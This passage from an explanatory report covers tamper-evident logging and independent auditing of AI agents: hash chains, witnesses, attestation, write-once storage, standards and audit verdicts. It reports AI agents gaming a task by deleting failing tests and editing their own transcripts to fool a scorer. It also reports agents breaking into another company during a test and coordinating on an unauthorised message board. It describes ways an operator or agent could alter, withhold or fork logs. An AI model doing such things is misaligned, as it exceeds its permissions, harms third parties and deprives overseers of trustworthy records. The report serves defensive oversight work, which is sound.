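These proofs only help if somebody requests them. Crosby and Wallach point out that whoever runs the log can tamper with a new event undetected if they know nobody will audit it. They therefore want whoever submits an event to send the resulting log head to auditors immediately, and auditors to compare the heads they receive. An agent's harness would normally submit the events. Who should hold the heads is a separate question, particularly when the company running the log is also the one being assessed.

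A Merkle tree is also much better at proving that an entry exists than at proving that an entry is absent. To check that an agent never opened the password file, a reader has to go through the whole log. In a summary of these structures, Google calls this a full audit and expects a few dedicated auditors to do it. The auditors must be able to read the entries, so the operator loses some of the privacy that short proofs offer.

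Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Their design also lets a logger delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. That would suit a company that has to delete customer data after a fixed period without appearing to have tampered with the log.

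### The interval between published heads

A head protects only the entries that came before it. Until the next head leaves the machine, whoever controls the log can replace the entries added since the last one, recompute the digests and publish a head for the altered version. The number of exposed entries is at most the rate of new entries multiplied by the time between heads. For an agent that takes two actions a second, with one head a minute, that is up to 120 entries.

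| Time between heads | Tool calls at 2 a second | Kernel events at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 1,000 |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 10,000 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 60,000 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 900,000 |

These figures assume that every head arrives. If the running task can block the network path for an hour, 7,200 tool calls are exposed at the same call rate. The recipient should therefore treat a late head as a warning sign and find out what delayed it.

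Publishing heads more often reduces this exposure, and a head is so small that publishing one every second is usually practical. The operator can also set the recorder to publish after a set number of entries or a set time, whichever comes first, so that a burst of activity doesn't leave hundreds of entries exposed. Before an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, the harness can wait for an outside party to confirm the head that covers the request.

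Evolving keys also reduce the exposure. If the recorder changes its key after every entry, a task that takes it over halfway through the minute can delete the entries from the first half but can't forge replacements. This doesn't work against the company that runs the recorder, because the company had the starting key. Only heads that have already left the company's control protect against it.

### An IETF draft for agent logs

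*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format that applies several of these ideas to agents. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but it is not an IETF standard. Sharif intends it for the standards track, but anyone can submit such a draft, and its text states that it should be cited only as work in progress. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's website listed the first version, from March 2026, with no publication stream and no responsible area director.

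Each record is a JSON object that includes the SHA-256 digest of the previous record. The last record of a session contains a digest of the whole sequence before it, and Sharif recommends storing that digest in a separate append-only system. If the agent stops abnormally and leaves no closing record, monitoring software should add one that lists a crash as the cause. However, a log that someone has cut short could get the same label.

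The signing rules need more work. Version 01 allows agents at the two lowest trust levels to write their own records. At higher levels, it recommends an independent recorder with its own key. But the procedure still uses the agent's private key to sign records and its public key to verify them. An implementer who followed it literally could give the running task access to the signing key, which it shouldn't have.

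*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), a competing individual draft, is clearer on this point. The platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own record, but the platform can still forge it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is another individual draft, so the IETF may well end up with something different from any of these.

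Sharif's format also stores digests in place of raw inputs and outputs, to protect personal data. For the call that ran cleanup.sh, the record would contain the tool's name and a digest of its parameters. An auditor who already had the command could confirm that it matched the digest, but nobody could read the command from the record alone. The full text has to be kept in a second system, which needs its own protection. Digests also don't fully protect privacy, because if an input is short or predictable, someone can hash likely guesses until one matches.

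Deletion is another weak point. When the law requires a record to be erased, Sharif's format replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the old digest, so the rest of the chain still verifies. A person with write authority could turn an incriminating record into a tombstone, citing data protection, without changing the log head. A reader would see that a record was gone, but the format doesn't require a fresh signature from whoever approved the deletion, so a company that uses it should add one.

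Version 01 added a field for whether the recorder wrote an entry before or after the action. This is useful because an entry written beforehand can show that a policy check took place in time. But the chain only fixes the order of the entries. A dishonest recorder could write "before" on an entry it made afterwards, and every digest would still match. An outside timestamp limits this by showing the latest time the entry could have been written. Sharif puts the delay from timestamping at 50 to 200 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds for hashing and signing a record.

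### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder they built and tested that combines most of these techniques. Each entry covers an action from the proposed tool call to its effects, including any policy check, human approval or delegation. The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree. It then combines each tree's root with the previous group's digest to form a new digest, which it publishes on a public blockchain. Under the paper's assumptions, neither the agent nor its operator can rewrite this shared ledger.

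They measured the cost by adding one layer at a time, with 10,000 synthetic events in each run:

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 microseconds | 30.7 microseconds | 272 |
| Structured entries | 6.0 microseconds | 10.0 microseconds | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 76.8 microseconds | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 |
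| With blockchain publication | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds an event, about 27 more than a plain JSON log. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but it is the total. Either number is negligible next to a model call. The 30 milliseconds come from preparing a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event, which a production system could do in the background. That figure doesn't include the time the blockchain takes to accept the transaction.

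At the assumed prices, publishing a digest for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Publishing one for every ten events would raise the cost on the cheap network to $22.95. At two actions a second, a digest would be published every 50 seconds if each covers 100 events and every five seconds if each covers ten.

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits, nine of the ten deletions and all the reorderings. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. These tests left the later digests unchanged, but an attacker who recomputed them would have produced a valid chain at all ten positions.

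With Merkle trees, the detection rate rose to 100%, because the altered entry no longer matched the digest stored when its group was complete. This result holds only if the attacker cannot reach the stored digests. It also depends on the final entry belonging to a complete group, which it did because the 10,000 entries divided evenly into groups of 100. An entry in an unfinished group would not yet have been protected.

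They also tested a forked log, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows different ones to different people. Each version is valid on its own, so neither the chain nor the trees exposed the fork. Comparing the versions with the published digests exposed it at all ten positions.

The structured entries may be the most useful part in everyday investigations. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search by field in the structured log returned only that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the incidents and the queries themselves, so the advantage will probably be smaller in real investigations.

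The recorder protects the events it receives, but ensuring that every event reaches it is an explicit non-goal. The log has no trace of an action that bypasses the gateway where the recorder sits. If someone suppresses an event before the recorder adds it to the chain, the chain has no gap. As a possible remedy, the system's designers suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, though they haven't built this. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't replaced the gateway.

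### Valid chains with false or missing entries

The five-entry log is misleading even if nobody has altered it. Its head would match the outside copy and every signature would be valid, but entry 5 shows all the tests passing because cleanup.sh deleted the three that failed. Entry 3 contains only the script's name and the output "done", so the deletions appear nowhere in the log.

In the earlier example, 5% of runs included a forbidden act, and a run with a clean record that nobody could edit still had a 0.26% chance of including one. A hash chain with a well-protected head gets an assessor close to that figure, because deleting an entry no longer produces a clean record. But if agents learn to route some forbidden acts around the recorder, so that it catches only half of them instead of 95%, the chance rises to about 2.6%, even though every digest matches. That is almost as high as the 2.7%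 for a plain text file from which agents delete half of the incriminating entries.

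## When the keeper of the log is also being assessed

Suppose a company runs the auth.ts job for a customer, who later complains that the agent deleted three working tests. The company has kept the recorder separate from the running task, chained the entries and signed every log head. These measures don't prevent the company itself from altering the record of its own product's mistake, because it controls the recorder's settings, the signing keys and the storage.

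Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act and argue that people should be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow this. A customer can do little to contest an agent's actions if the only evidence is the company's own log.

### What an operator can still do

The company can decide before the run what to log. If its engineers configure the recorder to store commands but not file deletions, the log will be useless for this complaint, even though it is unaltered and correctly signed.

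The company can also withhold whole runs. Suppose the agent deletes tests it can't fix in 60% of runs, and an assessor asks for a sample run. If the company runs the job five times, the chance that the agent deletes no tests in at least one run is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The company can hand over that run with a valid hash chain and not mention the others.

Staff can also delete the entry for cleanup.sh before sealing the log with a published head. Even after sealing, the company can keep two versions of the log and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator.

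Companies sometimes omit records for innocent reasons, such as logging less to save money or discarding runs in which the sandbox broke. Someone reading a single log can't tell these omissions from dishonest ones, so the remedies all involve someone or something outside the company's control.

### Write-once storage

According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, no user of Amazon's S3 storage service, not even the account's root user, can overwrite or delete an object locked in "compliance mode" before its retention date. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the retention period, though users with the right permission can extend it. The only way to delete the object early is to delete the whole AWS account, which would be hard to do discreetly. An assessor who expects a serious dispute should still prefer an account that the log's keeper doesn't own.

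The details matter a lot here, because several weaker arrangements also go by the name Object Lock:

- In "governance mode", users with a special permission can delete locked objects. Amazon's web console sends the necessary override by default.
- A company can set a default retention period for all its logs, but settings on an individual upload take precedence. Staff could advertise a one-year default and upload an awkward file with a one-day lock. AWS lets customers set a minimum period in a separate policy, so an assessor should ask to see that policy and who can change it.
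- A lock covers one version of an object. Anyone with permission to write can add a newer version under the same name, and an ordinary delete request puts a marker on top that makes the file appear to be gone. The locked version is still there, but only a reader who lists all the versions will find it.

AWS also offers a variable lock period for investigations of unknown length. The file stays locked while an "event hold" is on and for a set time, such as one year, after someone releases it. A "legal hold" has no end date, but any user with the relevant permission can remove it, so it adds little protection against the company.

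Compliance mode is good evidence that a file hasn't changed since its upload, but it can't show what happened before then. The company could collect the entries on its own server, remove one, and lock the edited file. Write-once storage therefore works best when the recorder uploads entries within seconds. The company could also lock two different logs in two places.

### Witnesses and two versions of one log

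A witness is an outside party that keeps or countersigns log heads. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes developer Brian Kuan's small open-source recorder, which chains records of an agent's actions. Kuan wants a witness to store the entry count and latest digest at intervals. If the company that keeps the log also runs the witness, its customers can't treat these values as proof.

Witnesses can also expose a split log. Suppose the company gives a regulator the true five-entry log of the auth.ts run, and gives the customer a version where entry 3 is "list the test files" instead of "run cleanup.sh". Each log is a valid chain with a signed head, h_5 for the regulator and h_5′ for the customer. If the two readers compare heads, they will find two different signed heads for a five-entry log. An append-only log has only one head at each length, so the two signatures together prove the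 split to anyone who checks them.

If the customer had received a head after three entries and the regulator after five, they couldn't compare the two heads directly. They would instead ask the company for a consistency proof between them, which the company can't produce if the heads come from conflicting histories.

Most customers will never compare notes with a regulator, so witnesses can do it for them. Each witness remembers the last head it signed, and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any head that lacks signatures from at least k of the n witnesses. To get two conflicting heads accepted, the company needs k signatures on each, which means that at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, the choice of k looks like this:

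| Signatures required | Witnesses who must break the rules for a split to succeed | Witnesses who can be offline without stopping the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring only two of five witnesses to agree is useless, because the company can show one history to one pair and a different history to another. Requiring four of five seems sensible for a log that people may dispute. This reasoning assumes that the witnesses are independent, and five run by one contractor give protection closer to that of a single witness.

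Witnesses have only digests, so they can't tell whether an entry is true or whether the recorder missed something. They can help a little to expose withheld runs if the company has to log the start of each run before the agent's first call. An assessor who finds five starts but receives one transcript will ask about the other four. This doesn't help if the company runs agents it never registers.

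### Receipts under the IETF's SCITT architecture

This kind of service now has an official standard, although its designers intended it for software supply chains rather than agents. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines the architecture, known as SCITT. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a standards-track document with the consensus of the IETF community. The individual drafts for agent logs do not have that status.

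SCITT is meant for statements such as a software component list or a vulnerability scan, but the service doesn't need to understand the content. A company could use it to register the log head of an agent run:

1. The company signs a statement containing the run's identifier, the number of entries and the head.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its own published rules for accepting statements.
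3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt, which contains a proof that the statement is in the log.
4. The customer checks the receipt with the service's public key, without having to contact the service.

The company can register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts. A customer who distrusts one service can rely on another's receipt. Each service must register its acceptance rules in its own log, so auditors can later check which rules applied to a statement.

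Birkholz and colleagues warn that a registered statement may be false, because registration proves only that the company made it. Companies can also refuse to register statements, or register only some of them, and readers can't assume that statements entered the log in the order the company issued them. They advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This protects against a company that hands over an unregistered log, but not against one that doesn't disclose a run.

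The service can also misbehave by showing inconsistent histories to different readers. This is called "equivocation" in SCITT, and readers can prove it from conflicting receipts. The standard doesn't cover what happens to the service afterwards. It does allow a service whose signing key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. That may be the right response, but to an outsider it looks a lot like the tampering the log was supposed to reveal, so customers should keep their old receipts.

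### Proving which program ran

A witness can't tell whether the company replaced an honest recorder with one that drops awkward entries, but hardware attestation can help. The recorder runs in an enclave, the kind of protected memory that Custos uses, and the hardware signs a digest of the software that started there, using a key that nobody can extract. A reader can then compare the signed digest with the honest recorder's known digest. Before that, someone must have read the honest recorder's source code and rebuilt it to confirm that it produces the known digest.

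The same method can cover an evaluation program. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who won't share a model's weights and an auditor who won't share the test questions because the developer could use them to cheat. In their design, an enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a digest of the image together with that key. After checking the signature, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signature that ties it to digests of the model, the program and the questions.

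Later, a user can get a similar signature with each answer, which shows that the answer came from the model with that score. This would catch a company that had one model audited and sold another. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident.

They tested the design with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The enclaves came from Amazon and couldn't use a GPU. The accuracy column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

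| Arrangement | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Four cores without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the work 2.2 times as expensive, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Running without a GPU added much more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times compared with a GPU, but their prices give about 48 times for the enclave. The lower figure matches the cost of running on the four cores without an enclave. At the measured speeds, 50,000 tokens would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the GPU, so this prototype is too slow for most agent work.

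They expect enclaves that support GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, but they haven't measured this. That much overhead would be acceptable for an important evaluation.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same audit on several vendors' hardware would let readers choose which vendor's signature to trust, but it would also increase the risk of leaking the model or the questions, because an attacker would need to break only one enclave.

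An enclave's connection to the outside world normally passes through its host machine, so a company could also withhold a run by blocking an unwelcome score before publication, then try again. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model, and blocking a score seems to be one. An auditor could counter this by publishing the time of each planned audit in advance and treating a missing score as a failure.

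For an agent, attesting the recorder covers even less of the problem. Attestation shows that the stated recorder ran, but the company still decides which events to send to it and whether to run other agents without a recorder. A tool result from outside the enclave can also already be false when it arrives.

### An evaluator with access to the systems

The remaining option is to give an outsider access. An evaluator with accounts on the company's systems can read the recorder's configuration, start test runs without warning, and copy raw logs before anyone prepares them for inspection. OpenAI gave some access of this kind to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kuan compares the situation to SOC 2, a common type of security report on software vendors, which has to come from an independent auditor because buyers have little reason to accept a vendor's own logs.

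An evaluator who has an independent list of runs, such as a model provider's bills, can compare it with the log to look for withheld runs. If the company has removed 1% of its runs and the evaluator checks the log for 300 runs picked at random from the provider's list, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the company has removed only one run in 100,000, the evaluator will almost certainly miss it unless they know which run to look for.

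After an incident, the best independent record may belong to the victim. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, a commentary by the lawyer Losey, recounts how the two companies at first thought they were dealing with separate incidents. OpenAI then found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, because someone had used them in the breach of its systems. Even if OpenAI had wanted to hide what its agents did, it had no control over Hugging Face's logs.

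Access to evidence doesn't help if the evidence no longer exists. Losey points out that records of one incident may be spread across the model's environment, cloud systems and other companies' platforms, some of which delete records on a schedule. There may also be too many records for people to read. OpenAI's investigation has involved more than seven billion logs, and both companies used AI to go through their records.

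The company also chooses which systems the evaluator can enter and for how long, and it can end the arrangement. Everyone else has to trust the evaluator's account of what the logs contained. The evaluator should therefore report what access it asked for and didn't get.

### What a full record exposes

Everything so far favours recording more and giving copies to more people, but a complete log of an agent's work is dangerous to hold. It may contain customers' emails, medical details and source code. NIST warns that people often leave keys and access tokens unprotected in logs, and anyone who obtains such a token can use it. If five witnesses each held a full copy, thieves could steal the log from any of them.

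A company can avoid most of this by sending witnesses only digests. SCITT allows it to register a digest in place of a large or sensitive statement, although the timing of entries can still reveal something about its work. The company keeps the full text and produces it in a dispute. If it claims to have lost the file, the witness can at least prove that the file existed.

Removing secrets before they reach the log is harder. Kuan's recorder replaces raw values with digests and keeps a summary, which it redacts using patterns that match common formats for secrets and personal data. A password that looks like an ordinary word would probably get through. Heavier redaction might catch it, but could also remove a file name an investigator needs.

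Contracts can also remove evidence. Some model providers offer business customers no-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs after processing them. Customers have good reason to ask for this, since it protects confidential data, but it also removes the copy that an assessor could otherwise use to check the company's log. As a compromise, the provider could keep only the number of calls, their times and a keyed digest of each, which would reveal omissions from the company's log without storing the text.

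### Deleting from a log that can't forget

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. Erasing data from an append-only log is hard. In S3's compliance mode, nobody can delete a file before its retention period ends, so a company that locks raw personal data for seven years may be unable to meet both its commitment to its auditors and its duties to its customers.

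The usual solution is to encrypt entries before logging them, with a separate key for each person or each run, and to compute the hash chain over the encrypted text. To erase someone's data, the company destroys that person's key. Nobody can then read those entries, but the chain still verifies because no stored byte has changed.

This has several limits:

- Every copy of the key has to go, including those in backups and with anyone who was allowed to read the log.
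- Destroying the key does nothing about text that someone has already decrypted and saved.
- The times, sizes and tool names often remain readable, and may be enough to identify a person.
- The encrypted text still exists, so a future weakness in the encryption could make it readable again. Data protection authorities may not accept this as erasure in every case.

The keys also have to be independent of each other. In the Schneier and Kelsey scheme, for example, destroying one entry's key doesn't help while the starting key exists, because the destroyed key can be derived from it again.

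Key deletion also gives the company a way to destroy evidence, as Sharif's tombstones do. Staff could delete the key for the auth.ts run and cite a privacy request. As with tombstones, the company can require a signature from whoever approved the deletion. It can also split each key with an outside party, so that a full record is meant to survive until both agree to erase it. Neither measure stops the company from destroying its half of the key and claiming it was an accident, but an assessor would be right to treat such a loss as suspicious.

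### Binding law

The EU AI Act is binding, but its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit scoring. These duties would not normally cover a coding agent that fixes tests.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its sale and monitoring its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, which could leave gaps when an agent's records are spread over several companies.

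None of these three provisions mentions integrity, tamper-evidence or an independent keeper. The Act's cybersecurity article requires resilience against unauthorised third parties, and the operating company isn't one. A provider could apparently satisfy the logging articles with a plain text file that its staff can edit.

The duties also don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

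### Voluntary standards

Standards could fill in what the Act leaves out, but the relevant ones are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging events in AI systems, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September 2026. In January, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the date for its publication as a European standard.

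A separate European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists it as not harmonised under the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. Until either text is harmonised, following it is voluntary.

In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, has so far only asked questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to ensure that "agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. The draft doesn't spell out how an agent might alter its logs. Taken literally,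 the quoted wording also means that agents would write their own logs, which is the most important arrangement to avoid.

NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still open for comments in November 2026. Any eventual guide would be advisory, and its first version would cover agents inside organisations rather than unknown agents from outside.

AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, may go further. Kuan told Help Net Security that the standard now requires tamper-evident logging while the agent runs, and that insurers have started to ask about it too. Because he hopes to fund his project by selling a witness service, a buyer should check the standard's wording before relying on his account. A requirement for tamper evidence is also fairly weak when the company holds the log, because a chain with no outside witness might pass. For now, a customer who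 wants outside witnesses, a fixed retention period and access for an evaluator will probably have to write them into the contract.

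## Checking a record and reaching a verdict

An assessor who has the logs, the receipts and the access still has to decide what happened and whether it broke a rule. Suppose the contract for the auth.ts job forbids the agent from deleting a test file without the user's approval. The customer's assessor has the company's five-entry log, where entry 3 records the call that ran cleanup.sh. They also have a log head that a witness kept, the model provider's count of calls, and a kernel log that the host sent directly to another machine.

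### The order of checks

It makes sense to first establish who could have changed each record, because that determines how far the later checks can be relied on. For example, a valid signature is very weak evidence that a record is unaltered if the running task could use the signing key.

1. *Who had write authority during the run?* The assessor needs the settings and software versions from that day, since the current ones may differ. Here the harness and its log were outside the container, so the running task couldn't change the log. The company's administrators could, until the head reached the witness.
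2. *Do the digests and heads match?* The assessor recomputes the chain and gets h_5, which matches the witness's copy, as does the count of five entries.
3. *Are there gaps?* The sequence numbers run from 1 to 5 and every start marker has an end marker. Someone could still have left out a whole pair, so the assessor also looks at the provider's count. It shows six model calls, which fits five tool calls and a closing message.
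4. *Do independent records agree?* The kernel log has three deletions by a process that cleanup.sh started. The harness log has none, which is no contradiction in a log of commands. The assessor should compare in both directions, looking for kernel events without a tool call as well as tool calls without kernel events.
5. *What remains undecidable?* Neither log has a field for approvals. The assessor knows that the script deleted three test files, but not whether the user had agreed to it.

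A check can fail because an export program reordered the fields or the harness crashed, so a failure doesn't prove misconduct or identify a culprit. The assessor should note which entries the failure affects and keep using the rest.

How much a gap matters also depends on the verdict. One trustworthy entry showing an unapproved deletion is enough to establish a violation, even if half the log is missing. To find that the agent complied, the assessor needs a record of every action that could have broken the rule.

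### Comply, violate or undecidable

In *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), Nian and colleagues formally define a verdict as having five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record. Each part depends on a different property of the system, and they call these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | The cleanup.sh run, from the harness log |
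|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Five tool calls, without the deletions or the web request |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | No approvals, retries or compaction |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | Not for the approval rule |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent that made the call, but not who wanted the files gone |
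| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Yes as regards the running task, given where the log was |

Each dimension has two measures, action coverage and record fidelity. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. If the five tool calls, the three deletions and the web request all count as relevant, the harness log covers five of nine, or 56%. A kernel log that included network connections would raise this to nine of nine. Record fidelity measures how many of the necessary fields are recorded for the actions that do appear. It would still be low for the web request, because the kernel log has an address but no readable contents.

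A log that covers 90% of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand, so lifecycle coverage needs a second measure. Nian and colleagues count the missing steps, or the missing time, as well as the missing phases.

Checking a rule against the record can then show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide. This applies only to rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". The scheme does not cover whether an email disclosed something that could identify a customer, which Nian and colleagues list as an open problem.

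They also prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Let F be the set of fields the rule needs, and S the set of steps in the run whose entries could supply them. For the approval rule, F includes the approval, and S includes the deletions and any step where the user might have approved them.

- Deciding the rule requires every field in F to appear somewhere in the entries for S.
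- Suppose the recorder left one of those fields, f, out of every entry for S.
- Then the entries for S, taken together, don't contain all of F, so the rule is undecidable.

The proof does not depend on the number of entries. A log with no approval field is useless for checking this rule, whether it records five tool calls or ten million.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a deep result". It follows almost directly from calling the field required. It is still useful because an operator can apply it before the first run by writing down the rules, listing the fields each rule needs, and checking that the recorder stores those fields.

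The proof covers only fields that are missing everywhere. If the log recorded the user's answer for two of the three deletions, the approval field would appear somewhere in S and the proof would no longer apply, but nobody could tell whether the third deletion was allowed. If either recorded answer were a refusal, the verdict would be "violate" regardless of the answer for the third. An assessor therefore has to check each action against the rule separately.

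In the full scheme, a run counts as auditable if it passes a threshold on seven of the measures. Nian and colleagues don't explain where to set the thresholds and haven't yet completed an audit this way. They acknowledge that the supporting experiments all use their own tools. For now, the dimensions are more useful as a checklist than as a score.

### A signed log can still be the weaker one

The weakest part of the scheme is probably its integrity scale, because a log's level doesn't depend on who holds the signing key or who can write to the file. Level 0 has no protection. At Level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and Level 3 adds digital signatures.

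| Record | Level | Could the running task alter it undetected? | Could the operating company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log on a laptop, with the key in the user's account | 3 | Yes, unless a sandbox blocks it | Only with access to the laptop |
| Hash-chained file in the working directory, with no outside copy of the head | 2 | Yes | Only with access to the machine |
| Unsigned log on the company's append-only server | 1 | No | Yes, if its staff administer the server |
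| Signed log with a separate recorder and outside witnesses | 3 | No | Not once the heads have left |

The first and last rows get the same score, even though a task running without a sandbox could rewrite the entire first log. A customer who required Level 2 or higher would accept the first two records and reject the third, even though the third is better evidence of what the agent did.

Nian and colleagues put Aegis, their own checkpoint for tool calls, at Level 3 because it signs and chains its records. The Auditability Card, their suggested disclosure form, includes a question about what protects the record from modification, and their sample answer for Aegis names the signature and hash algorithms. A more informative question would be who could use the signing key, replace the file or stop new entries.

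A company can raise an old plain text log's level by signing it, but the signature can't show whether the log was changed before then. An assessor should check when each signature was made, using an outside timestamp if possible.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Few outside assessors have tried any of this on a serious incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is probably the best public example. It concerns the July 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

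They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning text, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack.

#### Alterations during the run and afterwards

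Who could write to the transcripts mattered from the start, because many of the agents wanted to change theirs. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved the task. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered tool-call records.

That figure is a minimum because it is based on 96 cases an AI classifier found, and METR knows of others the classifier missed. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR argues that these are so far from tampering that leaves no trace that, if agents had got that far, some cases in between should have turned up. This is reasonable, but it assumes the classifier would have spotted those cases. The transcripts showed agents preparing these alterations, so an assessor can at least identify the point after which a transcript's tool entries deserve less trust.

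These alterations affected entries as the recorder wrote them. Editing OpenAI's stored transcripts later would have been more serious, because it could have removed existing evidence. METR found no case where an agent managed this, but couldn't rule it out, partly because agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, the last day the investigation covered.

#### How METR measured what was missing

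METR's first set was much smaller, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this set left out, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript.

OpenAI then looked harder and found six of the fifteen. It also repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the set. OpenAI invited METR back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI chose them with a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

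METR didn't learn that agents had successfully altered tool-call records until it had the larger set, which also allowed it to piece together the large joint projects that led to the attack. If METR had taken the first set as complete, its report would have been wrong about the records it relied on.

METR repeated the test on the combined set with 100 new messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
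|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that stretch of the run | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message, but not the moment it did so | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

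The table's rows add up to 101. METR's text counts six messages in the middle group, but the table gives seven, so one row is presumably off by one. The figure of 93 is the same in the text and the table.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. A standard way to express it is the Wilson interval, which for a sample share p, a sample size n and 95% confidence (z = 1.96) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

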